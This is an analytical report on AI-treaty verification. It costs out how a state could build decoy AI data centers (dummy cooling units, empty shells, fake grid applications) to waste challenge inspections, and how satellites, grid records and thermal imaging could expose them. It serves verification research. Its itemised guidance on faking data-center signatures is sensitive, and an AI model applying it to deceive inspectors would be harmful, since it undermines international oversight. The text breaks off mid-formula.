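# The cost of building a convincing dummy AI data center compared with the cost of inspecting it

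## Why a state might build a fake AI data center, and what a real one costs

A decoy AI data center is a site that a state builds or arranges to look like an undeclared AI data center, although it holds no working AI cluster. A decoy makes sense only under an international agreement that limits AI development. If states have promised not to run large AI projects in secret, their rivals will look for secret ones, and a state that knows what its rivals are looking for can fake it. Whether a decoy is worth building depends on how much it costs and how much the rivals spend to find out that it is fake.

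No such agreement is in force. Any serious one would need the consent of the United States and China, which have so far only talked. In September 2026 they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. In late November they reached an understanding that humans should make the major military decisions, though Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. None of these steps caps computing. Caps exist only in proposals, which are openly conditional. For example, the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University used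 33 past treaties to sketch inspections for a future AI treaty, but set aside whether such a treaty is politically achievable.

### What the proposals would limit

Most of the proposals rely on counting computation. A developer trains an AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations, called FLOP (floating-point operations), on specialized chips. These chips are expensive, few companies can make them, and training a leading model takes thousands at once, which gives a treaty something physical to regulate. Computing capacity is usually measured against Nvidia's H100 chip. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the capacity of one H100, whatever hardware supplies it.

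A group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the race to superintelligent AI, proposes the lowest limits. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. It would also require any cluster larger than 16 H100e, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, to be in a declared facility. The group chose 16 because a cluster of that size, running at 8-bit precision and half its peak speed, needs about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so small private clusters could stay outside the system without much danger. The group concedes that the political will for its draft does not yet exist.

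Other drafts set much higher thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name thresholds. Two of these, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, prohibit training only above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Both also limit cluster speed. *A Narrow Path* would license clusters above 10^17 operations a second and prohibit them above 10^19, and *Keep the Future Human* sets each threshold ten times higher. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so supervision would begin at roughly 100 H100s under *A Narrow Path* and roughly 1,000 under *Keep the Future Human*, compared with 16 in the strictest draft. The bans on fast clusters would begin at about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, respectively. With a lower threshold,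 a verifier has to take smaller and cheaper sites seriously.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification as the processes and tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules. Without it, states may refuse to limit themselves, since one-sided restraint could leave them at a disadvantage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into confirming that declared computing complies with the rules and confirming that no undeclared computing exists. Decoys interfere with the second task, which is already the weaker one. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to trying to spot covert data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as thresholds drop, the search for undeclared sites will fail before other controls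 do, because smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings. They also estimate that around a million existing AI chips are unaccounted for, so a verifier cannot dismiss a suspicious building by assuming that nobody has the chips to fill it.

The search would normally start with national technical means, a state's own remote monitoring, chiefly by satellites and signals intelligence. This monitoring needs no access to the other state's territory. Analysts look for signatures, the observable traces of a facility, such as rooftop chillers, steady heat or a large power draw. A doubtful site then gets screening checks, which are cheap tests such as a new satellite image or a request for records. If doubt remains, another party can seek a challenge inspection, a visit to the suspect site at short notice. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the request needs credible information and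 the consensus of an executive council that at first consists of the United States and China. The host must then open the site within 24 hours. No country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year, and each of the 20 can be called an inspection slot.

### What a deceiver would gain

Inspections have been scarce in arms control before. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts that Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Seismology could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the site, but every visit was also an opportunity to spy. The governments, not technical experts, set the two numbers, based on how much doubt each would accept. The talks produced no comprehensive ban, and the treaty signed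 later that year left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive inspection.

If inspectors have a fixed number of visits, a state can try to use them up on decoys so that a real hidden site escapes inspection. Suppose a country has one secret data center and 19 innocent sites that look just as suspicious from outside. Inspectors with 20 visits a year can check every site and are certain to reach the real one. If the country adds 20 decoys that nobody can tell from the rest, the chance of reaching it that year falls to one in two, and with 60 decoys it falls to one in four. Real inspectors would not pick at random, because screening is meant to give them reasons to prefer one site over another. But even a delay could help a cheat. On the assumptions that Scher and colleagues use, 10,000 H100e would pass their 10^24 FLOP limit in little more than a day, and 100,000 would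 pass it in under three hours.

The deceiver may also want the inspecting side to look foolish. A government that demands entry to a foreign site and finds nothing loses some credibility, which makes its next request harder to justify. Daley points out that political actors sometimes use genuine uncertainty strategically, raising the standard of proof until no agreement can meet it. A run of false alarms would help them do this. Even a state that has no secret data center and keeps every rule could have this motive if it resents the agreement.

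A state that wants to embarrass the inspectors, however, needs an innocent explanation for the site. Inspectors who find rows of dummy servers have caught the host in a deliberate fraud, which embarrasses the host instead. A bare imitation can therefore waste an inspection slot, but embarrassing the inspectors requires a building with a believable purpose of its own, which probably costs more.

### Decoys, hidden sites and lookalikes

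Writing on how states might cheat has dealt mostly with concealment rather than decoys. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) pairs each method of remote detection with examples of how a state might evade it, such as putting the data center underground or inside a power plant, pumping its heat into a large body of water, and buying through shell corporations. These all make a real facility harder to find, whereas a decoy draws attention to a fake one. The difference could matter legally too. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids interference with remote monitoring and "deliberate concealment measures" that impede it. A host could argue that a decoy conceals nothing, so negotiators who wanted to ban decoys would be wise to name them explicitly.

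A lookalike is a real facility with its own purpose that gives off many of the same signatures as an AI data center. Cryptocurrency mines are the clearest case. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 of them in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW and single sites as large as 500 MW. Smelters, chip factories and paper mills also draw heavy power around the clock. Scher and colleagues suggest that verifiers might have to visit every aluminum smelter to make sure that nobody has secretly converted one. A lookalike differs from a decoy in intent, which can't be seen in a photograph. A state can therefore turn an existing mine into a decoy by arranging it to arouse suspicion, instead of building one from scratch.

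The main difficulty for the deceiver is that a state with a real secret cluster would try to hide it, and a competent one would use the methods that Wasil and colleagues list, or better ones. An analyst should therefore be suspicious of a site that shows every signature at full strength. A convincing decoy has to look like a data center that somebody tried to hide but hid badly.

A decoy meant to look like a badly hidden data center is more believable if it is large. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities of 10,000 H100e are still mostly detectable when nobody hides them. With active concealment, they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e, though they think the larger size would be difficult to hide. Verifiers could therefore easily believe that the owner of a visible 100,000 H100e site had tried to hide it and failed. If the site were a tenth of that size,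 they would be more likely to wonder why the owner had made so little effort to hide it. However, the larger decoy is also far more expensive. Verifiers can't just ignore conspicuous sites either, because a cheat who learned of that rule would put the real cluster in plain view.

### The price of the real thing

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what a decoy would cost, so any total has to come from component prices, starting with those of a real data center. This report uses two example sites, one with 10 MW of IT power and one with 100 MW. IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment itself draws, excluding cooling and other overheads. The 10 MW site is near the size below which satellite searches become unreliable. With H100 chips, the two sites' computing speeds would also be close to the limits proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre for prohibiting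 a cluster outright.

The prices come from Epoch AI, a research group that catalogs large AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Methodology* gives a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for computing equipment (servers and networking) and $12 billion for construction (the facility, land and utility works).

| | 10 MW site | 100 MW site |
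|---|---|---|
| Peak draw including overheads | 12–14 MW | 120–140 MW |
| Capacity with H100 chips | 8,200–10,000 H100e | 82,000–100,000 H100e |
| Computing equipment | $260 million | $2.6 billion |
| Construction | $120 million | $1.2 billion |
| Total capital cost | $380 million | $3.8 billion |

These figures are rough. Epoch AI applies the same cost per watt to every site, regardless of its chips or opening date, and warns that actual costs vary significantly with the hardware, the negotiated price, local labor and tax abatements. Its catalog consists mostly of American sites and is skewed toward large ones, so scaling the figure down to 10 MW in another country assumes that the cost per watt stays the same. A small site may well cost more per watt because its fixed costs are spread over fewer megawatts. The figures also exclude operating costs.

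The capacity range comes from two ways of estimating how many chips 10 MW can power. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100e. An H100 draws 700 watts, and multiplying that by 1.74, the factor Epoch AI uses for servers and other IT overheads when it lacks exact data, gives about 1,220 watts per chip, or about 8,200 chips for 10 MW.

Newer chips fit far more computing into each megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry, last updated in September 2026, tracks a Nebraska site built in stages, with about 79 MW of IT power in each building. The first building, in 2024, held an estimated 40,000 H100e of Google's own chips, or about 5,000 per 10 MW. The third, which opened around the middle of 2026, added about 111,000, or 14,000 per 10 MW. Epoch AI projects 38,000 and 51,000 per 10 MW for the two buildings it expects in 2028. Each building still comes out at about $3 billion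 because the cost model is based on power capacity, not the number or type of chips.

A site of a given size therefore becomes more worrying to a verifier with each generation of chips, even though it looks the same from outside. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about precision and utilization, a 10 MW site full of H100s would need more than three years to complete a 10^27 FLOP training run. At the densities Epoch AI projects for 2028, it would need eight to ten months. A 10 MW decoy would seem more threatening at the same rate, at no extra cost to its builder.

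Roughly two thirds of the cost of a real data center is for indoor equipment that satellites cannot see, so a deceiver can leave it out. Copying everything else in full would cost the construction share, $120 million for the smaller site and $1.2 billion for the larger, so a deceiver would look for ways to copy less. The exchange ratio is the deceiver's cost per inspection triggered divided by the inspecting side's cost per inspection. When it is below one, the deceiver spends less than the inspecting side. If a $120 million dummy triggered only one inspection, that inspection would have to cost more than $120 million for the ratio to fall below one, which would be an extraordinary amount for a single visit.

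## Buildings and cooling plant: what satellite photographs show and what it costs to imitate

A deceiver could avoid much of the construction cost of a real AI data center by building only the parts visible from above. The saving depends on what an analyst can recognize in an ordinary daylight photograph and how often someone photographs the site during construction.

### What an analyst looks for

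A data hall is usually the largest building on its site and has a flat, pale roof. Many warehouses look the same, so analysts pay more attention to the equipment around the building. Epoch AI looks for cooling units, backup generators and a substation together. AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling units normally stand on the roof or around the walls. From above, they look like rectangles with fans on top. The generators, usually diesel, form a row along the side of the hall. The substation connects the site to the grid and, in the United States, looks like a gray slab covered in boxes and cables.

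The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is a guide to this work and includes two case studies. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, tells generators apart from cooling units because generators lack fans, and treats a large building surrounded only by trucks and loading areas as a probable warehouse. Most of these features are visible at 50 centimeters per pixel, but counting the small fans on a chiller requires 30 centimeters or finer.

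There are exceptions. Substations in China often stand inside a rectangular building with only the cables showing, so an analyst has less to check. The standard Amazon Web Services building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. They also expect some confusion with other industrial buildings, and suggest that cooling may be the main difference. A decoy without visible cooling would probably pass for a warehouse, and nobody would ask to inspect it. Cooling plant, or something that looks like it, is therefore the most important equipment for a decoy to include.

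Analysts also rarely start from photographs alone. Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) describes a similar method on a national scale, in which researchers matched addresses to building outlines and then checked in sharp aerial images whether each building could reasonably be a large data center. This check was possible because operators repeat standard designs and campus layouts. An undeclared site in a rival country would have no press release or public address, so a verifier would need intelligence reports to know where to look, or would have to search without a lead.

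### The order in which a site appears

Satellites can photograph the inside of a data center during construction, until the roof is on. The Federation of American Scientists lists eight stages that an analyst can follow: site clearing, planning of the data hall, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of cooling and substations, and commissioning. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite, at 10 meters per pixel, show land clearing and new buildings. Sharper images of the foundations can show how the builder plans to arrange the rows of server racks.

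The case study of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, compares these stages with public statements by the builder, Khazna. In October 2024, Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW site, and a satellite image from the day before the announcement shows a perimeter and disturbed earth. In April 2025, the company reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows part of the foundation still missing, and the steel appears to have been only nearing completion in August. Khazna had first promised to be operating by the third quarter of 2025, and later moved the end of the initial phase to December 2026.

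Ajman is encouraging for a verifier because a few cheap images were enough to catch a false claim about progress, but the analyst already knew what the site was. According to the Federation's report, finding large data centers from scratch may not be feasible because their buildings can be too generic. The case therefore supports using satellites to monitor a known suspect site, but it is little help in estimating how many innocent buildings a verifier would suspect while searching for unknown ones.

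### Estimating computing power from fans

Once analysts have identified the cooling equipment, they can estimate how much computing it could support. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the cooling plant has to remove it. Epoch AI's model works in four steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling, such as air-cooled chillers or evaporative cooling towers.
2. Measure the units. The model uses the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of each unit.
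3. Estimate the cooling capacity per unit from a statistical relationship that Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of commercial products.
4. Convert the total into electrical power with two formulas.

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, so it lies between 1 and the peak PUE.

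With a cooling overhead of 1.2, a 10 MW site needs 12 MW of cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten say a typical air-cooled chiller provides a few hundred tons of refrigeration, and 300 to 400 tons is a little over 1 MW. An analyst would expect about ten chillers at the 10 MW site and about a hundred at the larger example site.

Epoch AI tested the model on Google's data center in Omaha. An image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. The permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW at the industry's standard rate. The two figures for cooling capacity agree closely, but Epoch AI puts the IT power of each Omaha building at only about 79 MW. The towers may have spare capacity or serve more than one building. In either case, an analyst who divided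 210.5 MW by a cooling overhead would overestimate the IT power of a single building.

Specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. The errors have been smaller where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, such as an estimate from the number of chips. In those cases, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the other figure. Epoch AI tuned the model on that reference data, though, so it may do worse on unfamiliar sites. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site it puts at 10 MW would usually be between about 7 and 14 MW.

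Misidentifying the equipment causes far larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model produced an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

The Federation's other case study, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, shows how different kinds of equipment can help narrow an estimate. The site has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, from which Epoch AI estimates about 200 to 500 MW. The images also show three substations. The local utility had published capacities of 8 MW and 150 MW for two of them, and the third is about as large as the 150 MW one. Together they suggest a supply of about 300 MW, which matches the utility's plans. But the analyst had helped compile Epoch AI's catalog, and the site was already famous, so this was not an independent or blind test.

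The model has a more serious weakness against decoys. It estimates how much the equipment could cool, not how much it is cooling, and a photograph can't show how fast a fan is turning. Empty metal boxes of the right shape and number would produce the same estimate as working chillers.

### How small a site can be and still stand out

These methods work best on large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the equipment that an analyst would see at three sizes.

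| IT power | Approximate capacity | Visible cooling | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 H100e | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Cooling towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of smaller ones |
| 1 MW | 1,000 H100e | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, including hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 kW | 100 H100e | Small condensers beside a 12-meter container | Packaged air conditioning: 43% of buildings |

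A 10 MW site is recognizable in satellite photographs because it has heavy cooling for a small building. Its servers fit into about 2,000 square meters, and few buildings of that size have cooling towers. At 1 MW the chillers look like those on a hotel, and at 100 kW nothing outside is distinctive.

The best evidence for a cutoff near 10 MW comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that searches for data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real cutoff could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single open study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

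For decoys, the classifier's false-positive rate (how often it flags a building that is not a data center) matters at least as much, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not report one. Even a very low rate could be a problem. The study of American data centers used a map with more than 64 million US building outlines, and wrongly flagging one in 10,000 of them would produce 6,400 false alarms in the United States alone. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of only 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW in the whole world. A verifier with thousands of false alarms would already need a cheap way to dismiss most of them, so a few decoys would add little work. If false alarms were rare, each decoy would stand out much more.

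Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bench CLS*, trained seven newer image-recognition models to sort satellite images of infrastructure into types such as airports, power plants and data centers. Data centers scored 77.6% on F1, a measure that falls when a model misses real examples or raises false alarms. Only airports and train stations scored higher. But every image had a piece of infrastructure at its center, and warehouses and factories were not among the types, so the score can't be converted into a false-alarm rate for a search of a whole country.

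The resolution was also only 10 meters per pixel, too coarse to show an individual chiller. The models presumably relied on the halls' size and surroundings, which an empty shell would share. An automated search at that resolution might easily find a decoy but have no way to distinguish it from a real data center.

A decoy much smaller than 10 MW would be cheap, but its appearance would give inspectors little reason to visit. The deceiver would have to attract their attention some other way, such as with a suspicious purchase or a leaked report.

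### What the visible parts cost

Epoch AI does not break down its construction figure of $12 million per megawatt into shell, cooling, electrical plant and land, so the shares below are assumptions. Electrical plant has the largest share, as it usually does in a data center.

| Part | Assumed share | 10 MW site | 100 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical plant, including generators and substation | 40% | $48 million | $480 million |
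| Cooling plant | 20% | $24 million | $240 million |
| Building shell | 15% | $18 million | $180 million |
| Interior fit-out | 15% | $18 million | $180 million |
| Land, site and utility works | 10% | $12 million | $120 million |
| Total | 100% | $120 million | $1.2 billion |

The Ajman site offers a rough check on the assumed shell cost of $1.8 million per megawatt. Khazna announced a footprint of 100,000 square meters for 100 MW, or 1,000 square meters per megawatt. At that density, the shell would cost $1,800 per square meter, which is plausible for a solid industrial building. The figure of 2,000 square meters for 10 MW implies a building a fifth as large per megawatt, and a correspondingly cheaper shell.

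An empty imitation needs no interior fit-out and can omit most of the electrical plant, which is also indoors. The next table gives the cost of what remains. The estimates are based on a plain steel building that costs $1,000 to $1,500 per square meter and a floor area of 200 to 1,000 square meters per megawatt. The prices for non-working equipment are guesses, expressed as a fraction of the price of working plant.

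| Visible part | Assumed cost of an imitation | 10 MW site | 100 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and site works | 50–100% of the real cost | $6–12 million | $60–120 million |
| Shell | Plain steel building | $2–15 million | $20–150 million |
| Cooling units | 10–25% of working plant | $2.4–6 million | $24–60 million |
| Generators and substation | 5–15% of working electrical plant | $2.4–7.2 million | $24–72 million |
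| Total | | $13–40 million | $130–400 million |

On these assumptions, an empty shell with non-working plant costs between about a tenth and a third as much as a fully fitted building without servers, and roughly 3% to 11% as much as a working AI data center. Most of the range comes from the land and the size of the shell rather than from the guesses about dummy equipment. If the deceiver bought real cooling units and left them switched off, the total for the smaller site would rise to between $34 million and $58 million, still less than half the cost of the fitted building.

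Nothing in the shell of a dummy data center would be hard to buy. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, point out that a data center on land needs only concrete, structural steel and cooling contractors, and that tens of thousands of firms worldwide are qualified to do the work. A verifier can't watch all of them the way it might watch the few companies that make AI chips.

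The fully fitted building has one financial advantage over the empty imitation, because the state can use it afterward. The state could fill it with permitted computers or lease it to a company, whereas a shed surrounded by empty boxes is worth little more than its land and steel. If the state expected to use the building after two years, and money cost it 8% a year, the delay would cost about $20 million on a $120 million building, which is within the cost range for the empty imitation. The host could also give a believable explanation for an unused fitted hall, because developers do build data centers before they have tenants. But the saving disappears if nobody wants a data center there, or if the agreement leaves the state with no permitted chips to put in it.

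### What repeated photographs would expose

A deceiver who builds only the exterior has to make it convincing at every stage, because satellites may have photographed the site long before anyone suspected it. An analyst can compare those older images with the usual construction sequence. Chillers that arrive before the building has walls would look odd, as would a floor with no sign of preparation for racks. A dummy could be finished early because it needs no electrical fit-out or testing, but finishing too early would also look suspicious. The Federation's analyst considered even Khazna's original 15-month schedule too fast to be credible for a real 100 MW site. To avoid that suspicion, a deceiver has to build slowly, which makes it harder to produce decoys at short notice.

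Equipment that never runs is harder to spot in daylight. Cooling towers in use often give off visible vapor in cold weather, so a winter of images without any would be suspicious. Air-cooled chillers give off no vapor, so an analyst would need thermal images or evidence of the site's electrical load to tell whether they are running.

Real data centers sometimes look just as odd. Microsoft paused construction of Fairwater's second phase in January 2025. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, by SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, describes a 50 MW building on the Vineland campus that was due to start in October 2025. Drone images from March 2026 show all its rooftop cooling in place, but the building was not operating. A verifier also can't dismiss every stalled or idle site as a fake, because a cheat could leave a real data center idle until analysts lost interest and then install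 the chips.

Five idle months therefore prove very little, though two idle years would be hard to explain. The agreement's limits determine whether a verifier can wait that long. A ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP leaves years to take more photographs of a site with 10,000 H100e, but only about four months for one with 100,000. Under the much lower limit that Scher and colleagues propose, either site could break the rule within about a day of being switched on, so the verifier would have to decide, while the building still looked unfinished, whether to inspect it.

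## Grid connection, electricity and heat

If photographs don't show whether a building is a real data center, a verifier can also check its electricity supply. The owner of a real AI data center applies for a grid connection, a utility builds a line and a substation, and the chips then draw power. Faking an application costs almost nothing, but a working substation costs millions of dollars, and drawing power adds to the electricity bill every hour.

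### Applications for a grid connection

Private developers in the United States have shown how easy it is to apply for power that may never be used. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs most of the Texas grid. Its queue of requests from large power users grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, Latitude Media reported. ERCOT's chief executive put the queue at about 474 GW in June 2026, roughly 90% of it for data centers (Vegas, 2026, *ERCOT Update*).

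A company could join the queue just by filling in an information form, and The Texas Tribune (2026) described speculators who did so without doing the work needed to finance or build anything. In June, more than 300 GW of the requests had no engineering study, and some lacked even a confirmed connection point, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record* puts the load operating in March 2026 at 3.9 GW, less than 1% of the queue. That comparison exaggerates the number of empty projects, because many developers don't want power until later years.

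Ohio offers the clearest evidence of what happens when applicants have to pay. The state's largest utility, AEP Ohio, stopped signing up new data centers in March 2023, according to Vorys' *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff*. By the summer of 2025, 50 customers wanted a total of 30 GW, about three times New York City's peak demand (Tomich, 2026, *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*). Under terms that took effect that July, a developer had to control a site and pay between $10,000 and $100,000, depending on the size of the request, to get a formal study. By the September deadline, AEP Ohio (2025) had received requests for 36 sites totaling 13 GW. The requested load had fallen by more than half, although the remaining applicants paid at most $3.6 million between them. By February 2026, after developers had seen the contracts, only 5.6 GW remained.

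The contracts require far more money than the study fee. Under AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, a customer commits to a ramp-up period of up to four years and then another eight years. It must pay for most of its contracted capacity even if it doesn't use it all. It also has to guarantee half of the minimum charges for the whole term, unless it has a strong credit rating and plenty of cash. A customer can leave five years after the ramp-up by paying three more years of charges, which comes to the same total as staying to the end. A customer that contracted for 100 MW would eventually pay for at least 82.5 MW. At an assumed charge of $10 per kilowatt a month, that customer would owe about $10 million a year and have to guarantee more than $50 million.

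AEP Ohio attributes the decline to speculative projects dropping out, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). But some of the missing 24 GW may have come from serious developers who moved to states with easier terms.

Texas set a lower price for joining the queue, with less effect. Senate Bill 6, which the governor signed in June 2025, applies to loads above 75 MW. It requires developers to pay a $100,000 screening fee, prove that they control the site, and disclose parallel requests, according to the newsletter computeheatrate. Its article *Texas AI Buildout* argues that the queue kept growing anyway. To enter ERCOT's first group study, most large projects also had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt by July 24, 2026, according to the law firm Butler Snow. The 100 MW example site would draw 120 to 140 MW at its peak, so its owner would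 have to post $6 million to $7 million, less than 0.2% of the cost of a real data center of that size.

Many of the Texas projects dropped out because they did not meet technical requirements. Vegas counted 315 without a qualifying study and another 47 without the required technical model, which left 326 projects with about 205 GW. In mid-August, three weeks after the deadline for the security, officials still expected to audit 250 to 300 projects with about 200 GW of future demand, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026).

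The records that ERCOT requests would be more useful to a treaty verifier than the deposits. In its audit, ERCOT asks a sample of applicants for property agreements, construction contracts, agreements with future users, and purchase orders for equipment with long delivery times. A verifier could request the same records for screening, but checking them takes time, even for an operator with legal authority over the applicants. ERCOT did not plan to finish the audit until December 2026, as Weber (2026) reported in *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December*.

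Fees would do little to deter a state from filing fake applications for power. A private speculator loses money when it pays a utility, but a government that owns the utility only moves money between its own accounts, and it could also waive the fee. An application for power in a rival country is therefore almost worthless as evidence of a secret data center. A competent cheat would probably not mention a data center in its application.

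### What a working substation costs

A working connection is harder to fake because someone has to build it. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, includes a connection for a new customer near Cadiz, Ohio, in its planning document *Western Sub Regional RTEP* (2026). The customer expects to draw 61 MW in 2028 and 140 MW in 2030. The 2030 figure is about what the 100 MW example site would draw at its peak.

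| Work | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| New 138-kilovolt station | $14.2 million |
| New line, about 6.85 miles | $39.7 million |
| Link to the customer and upgrades to existing lines and stations | $24.4 million |
| Total | $78.3 million |

The utility presented the request in November 2025 and expects to have the connection in service in late September 2028, nearly three years later.

The plan lists no large transformers, which would reduce the voltage for the site at the customer's own station. If the site needs three, at an assumed price of $3 million to $6 million each, they would bring the total to between $87 million and $96 million. If large transformers also take two to three years to deliver, as assumed here, a deceiver who wanted to build faster than the utility in Ohio would need to have them already.

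A real connection on this scale would cost more than the dummy generators and substation for the 100 MW decoy, which came to between $24 million and $72 million. Half of the Cadiz estimate is for the new line, so the cost depends heavily on location. A site next to an existing high-voltage line would need little more than a station and transformers, and a closed smelter site might already have both.

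The 10 MW site could probably take its power from a local line, at an assumed cost of $4 million to $15 million. The upper figure is close to the price of the Cadiz station, and a bitcoin mining site provides some support for the lower one. Hut 8 built that complete powered site for an estimated $430,000 to $450,000 per megawatt, equivalent to about $4.4 million for 10 MW, according to Digitalisation World's *Hut 8 energises Vega Data Center*.

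A grid connection uses steel, copper and transformers that were needed elsewhere, so it costs the state something even if the state owns the utility, whereas a fee would not. The state can recover part of that value later by connecting a factory or moving the transformers. The delay may matter more than the money, because on the Ohio timetable a deceiver who wanted a large decoy ready for a particular year would have to start on the connection about three years earlier.

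A finished substation looks much the same in a photograph whether or not current is flowing, so its presence does not show that a site is using power. A site without a substation could still be a data center, because the owner could generate electricity there.

### What thermal images show

Thermal images can show whether the equipment is running. The chips in a 10 MW cluster give off about 10 MW of heat, whereas a building that draws no power stays close to the temperature of its surroundings.

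Ordinary satellite images sometimes show signs that a data center is operating. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* entry treats two buildings as operational because an image shows cars at the entrances and colored streaks on many of the cooling fans. The streaks appear because the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment, and the fans turn in between. But fans can run when there is no heat to remove, and they use far less power than a hall full of chips, so their movement is weaker evidence than heat.

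The British company SatVu sells thermal satellite images with a resolution of 3.5 meters per pixel. In December 2025 it released one of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. According to Satellite Evolution Group's *SatVu releases first-of-its-kind thermal image revealing true operational activity* (2025), distinct heat from the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards showed which parts of the mine were active and which were dormant. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) adds that one image covers 16 square kilometers, enough for a whole campus, and that a closer look shows which substation units are under load. The company expects to detect a data center starting up days or weeks before the owner announces it.

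In a thermal image at 3.5 meters per pixel, one of the 5.5-meter fans on Google's cooling towers in Omaha would cover only a pixel or two. The smaller fans on a chiller would blur together, but a row of working chillers should still stand out from a row of cold ones. An empty shell with dummy cooling units would therefore look cold, even if it might pass in a daylight image.

SatVu has a commercial interest in its account of Rockdale, and it describes which parts of the site were running but not how many megawatts they drew. An analyst also could not have told from the heat alone whether the site held Bitcoin machines or AI chips, because both turn electricity into the same heat.

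Coverage has also been thin. HotSat-1 took the Rockdale image, but its camera later failed, and SatVu had no working satellite when it released the picture (Payload, *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*). HotSat-2 is now in orbit, and SatVu released images from it in May 2026 (Developments Today, *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure*). A planned constellation could photograph a site up to 20 times a day, including at night (Lagonsin, 2026, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*).

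A cold site is not training anything, so a verifier who finds a suspicious building cold can save the inspection slot and keep watching, if images are frequent enough to show when the site starts up. The frequency needed depends on the agreement. Under the strict limit that Scher and colleagues propose, the verifier would need at least daily images of a site with 10,000 H100e, and an image about every two and a half hours for a site ten times larger. Twenty evenly spaced images a day would leave gaps of 72 minutes, short enough to catch the larger site running. But the run could still end before the host's 24-hour deadline for admitting inspectors, so with a strict limit and a large site, a verifier might reasonably ask to inspect a cold building.

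### The cost of drawing power

If the verifier does ignore cold buildings, a deceiver has to pay for electricity to get an inspection. The cost is simple to calculate:

Annual cost = average load in megawatts × 8,760 hours × price per megawatt-hour

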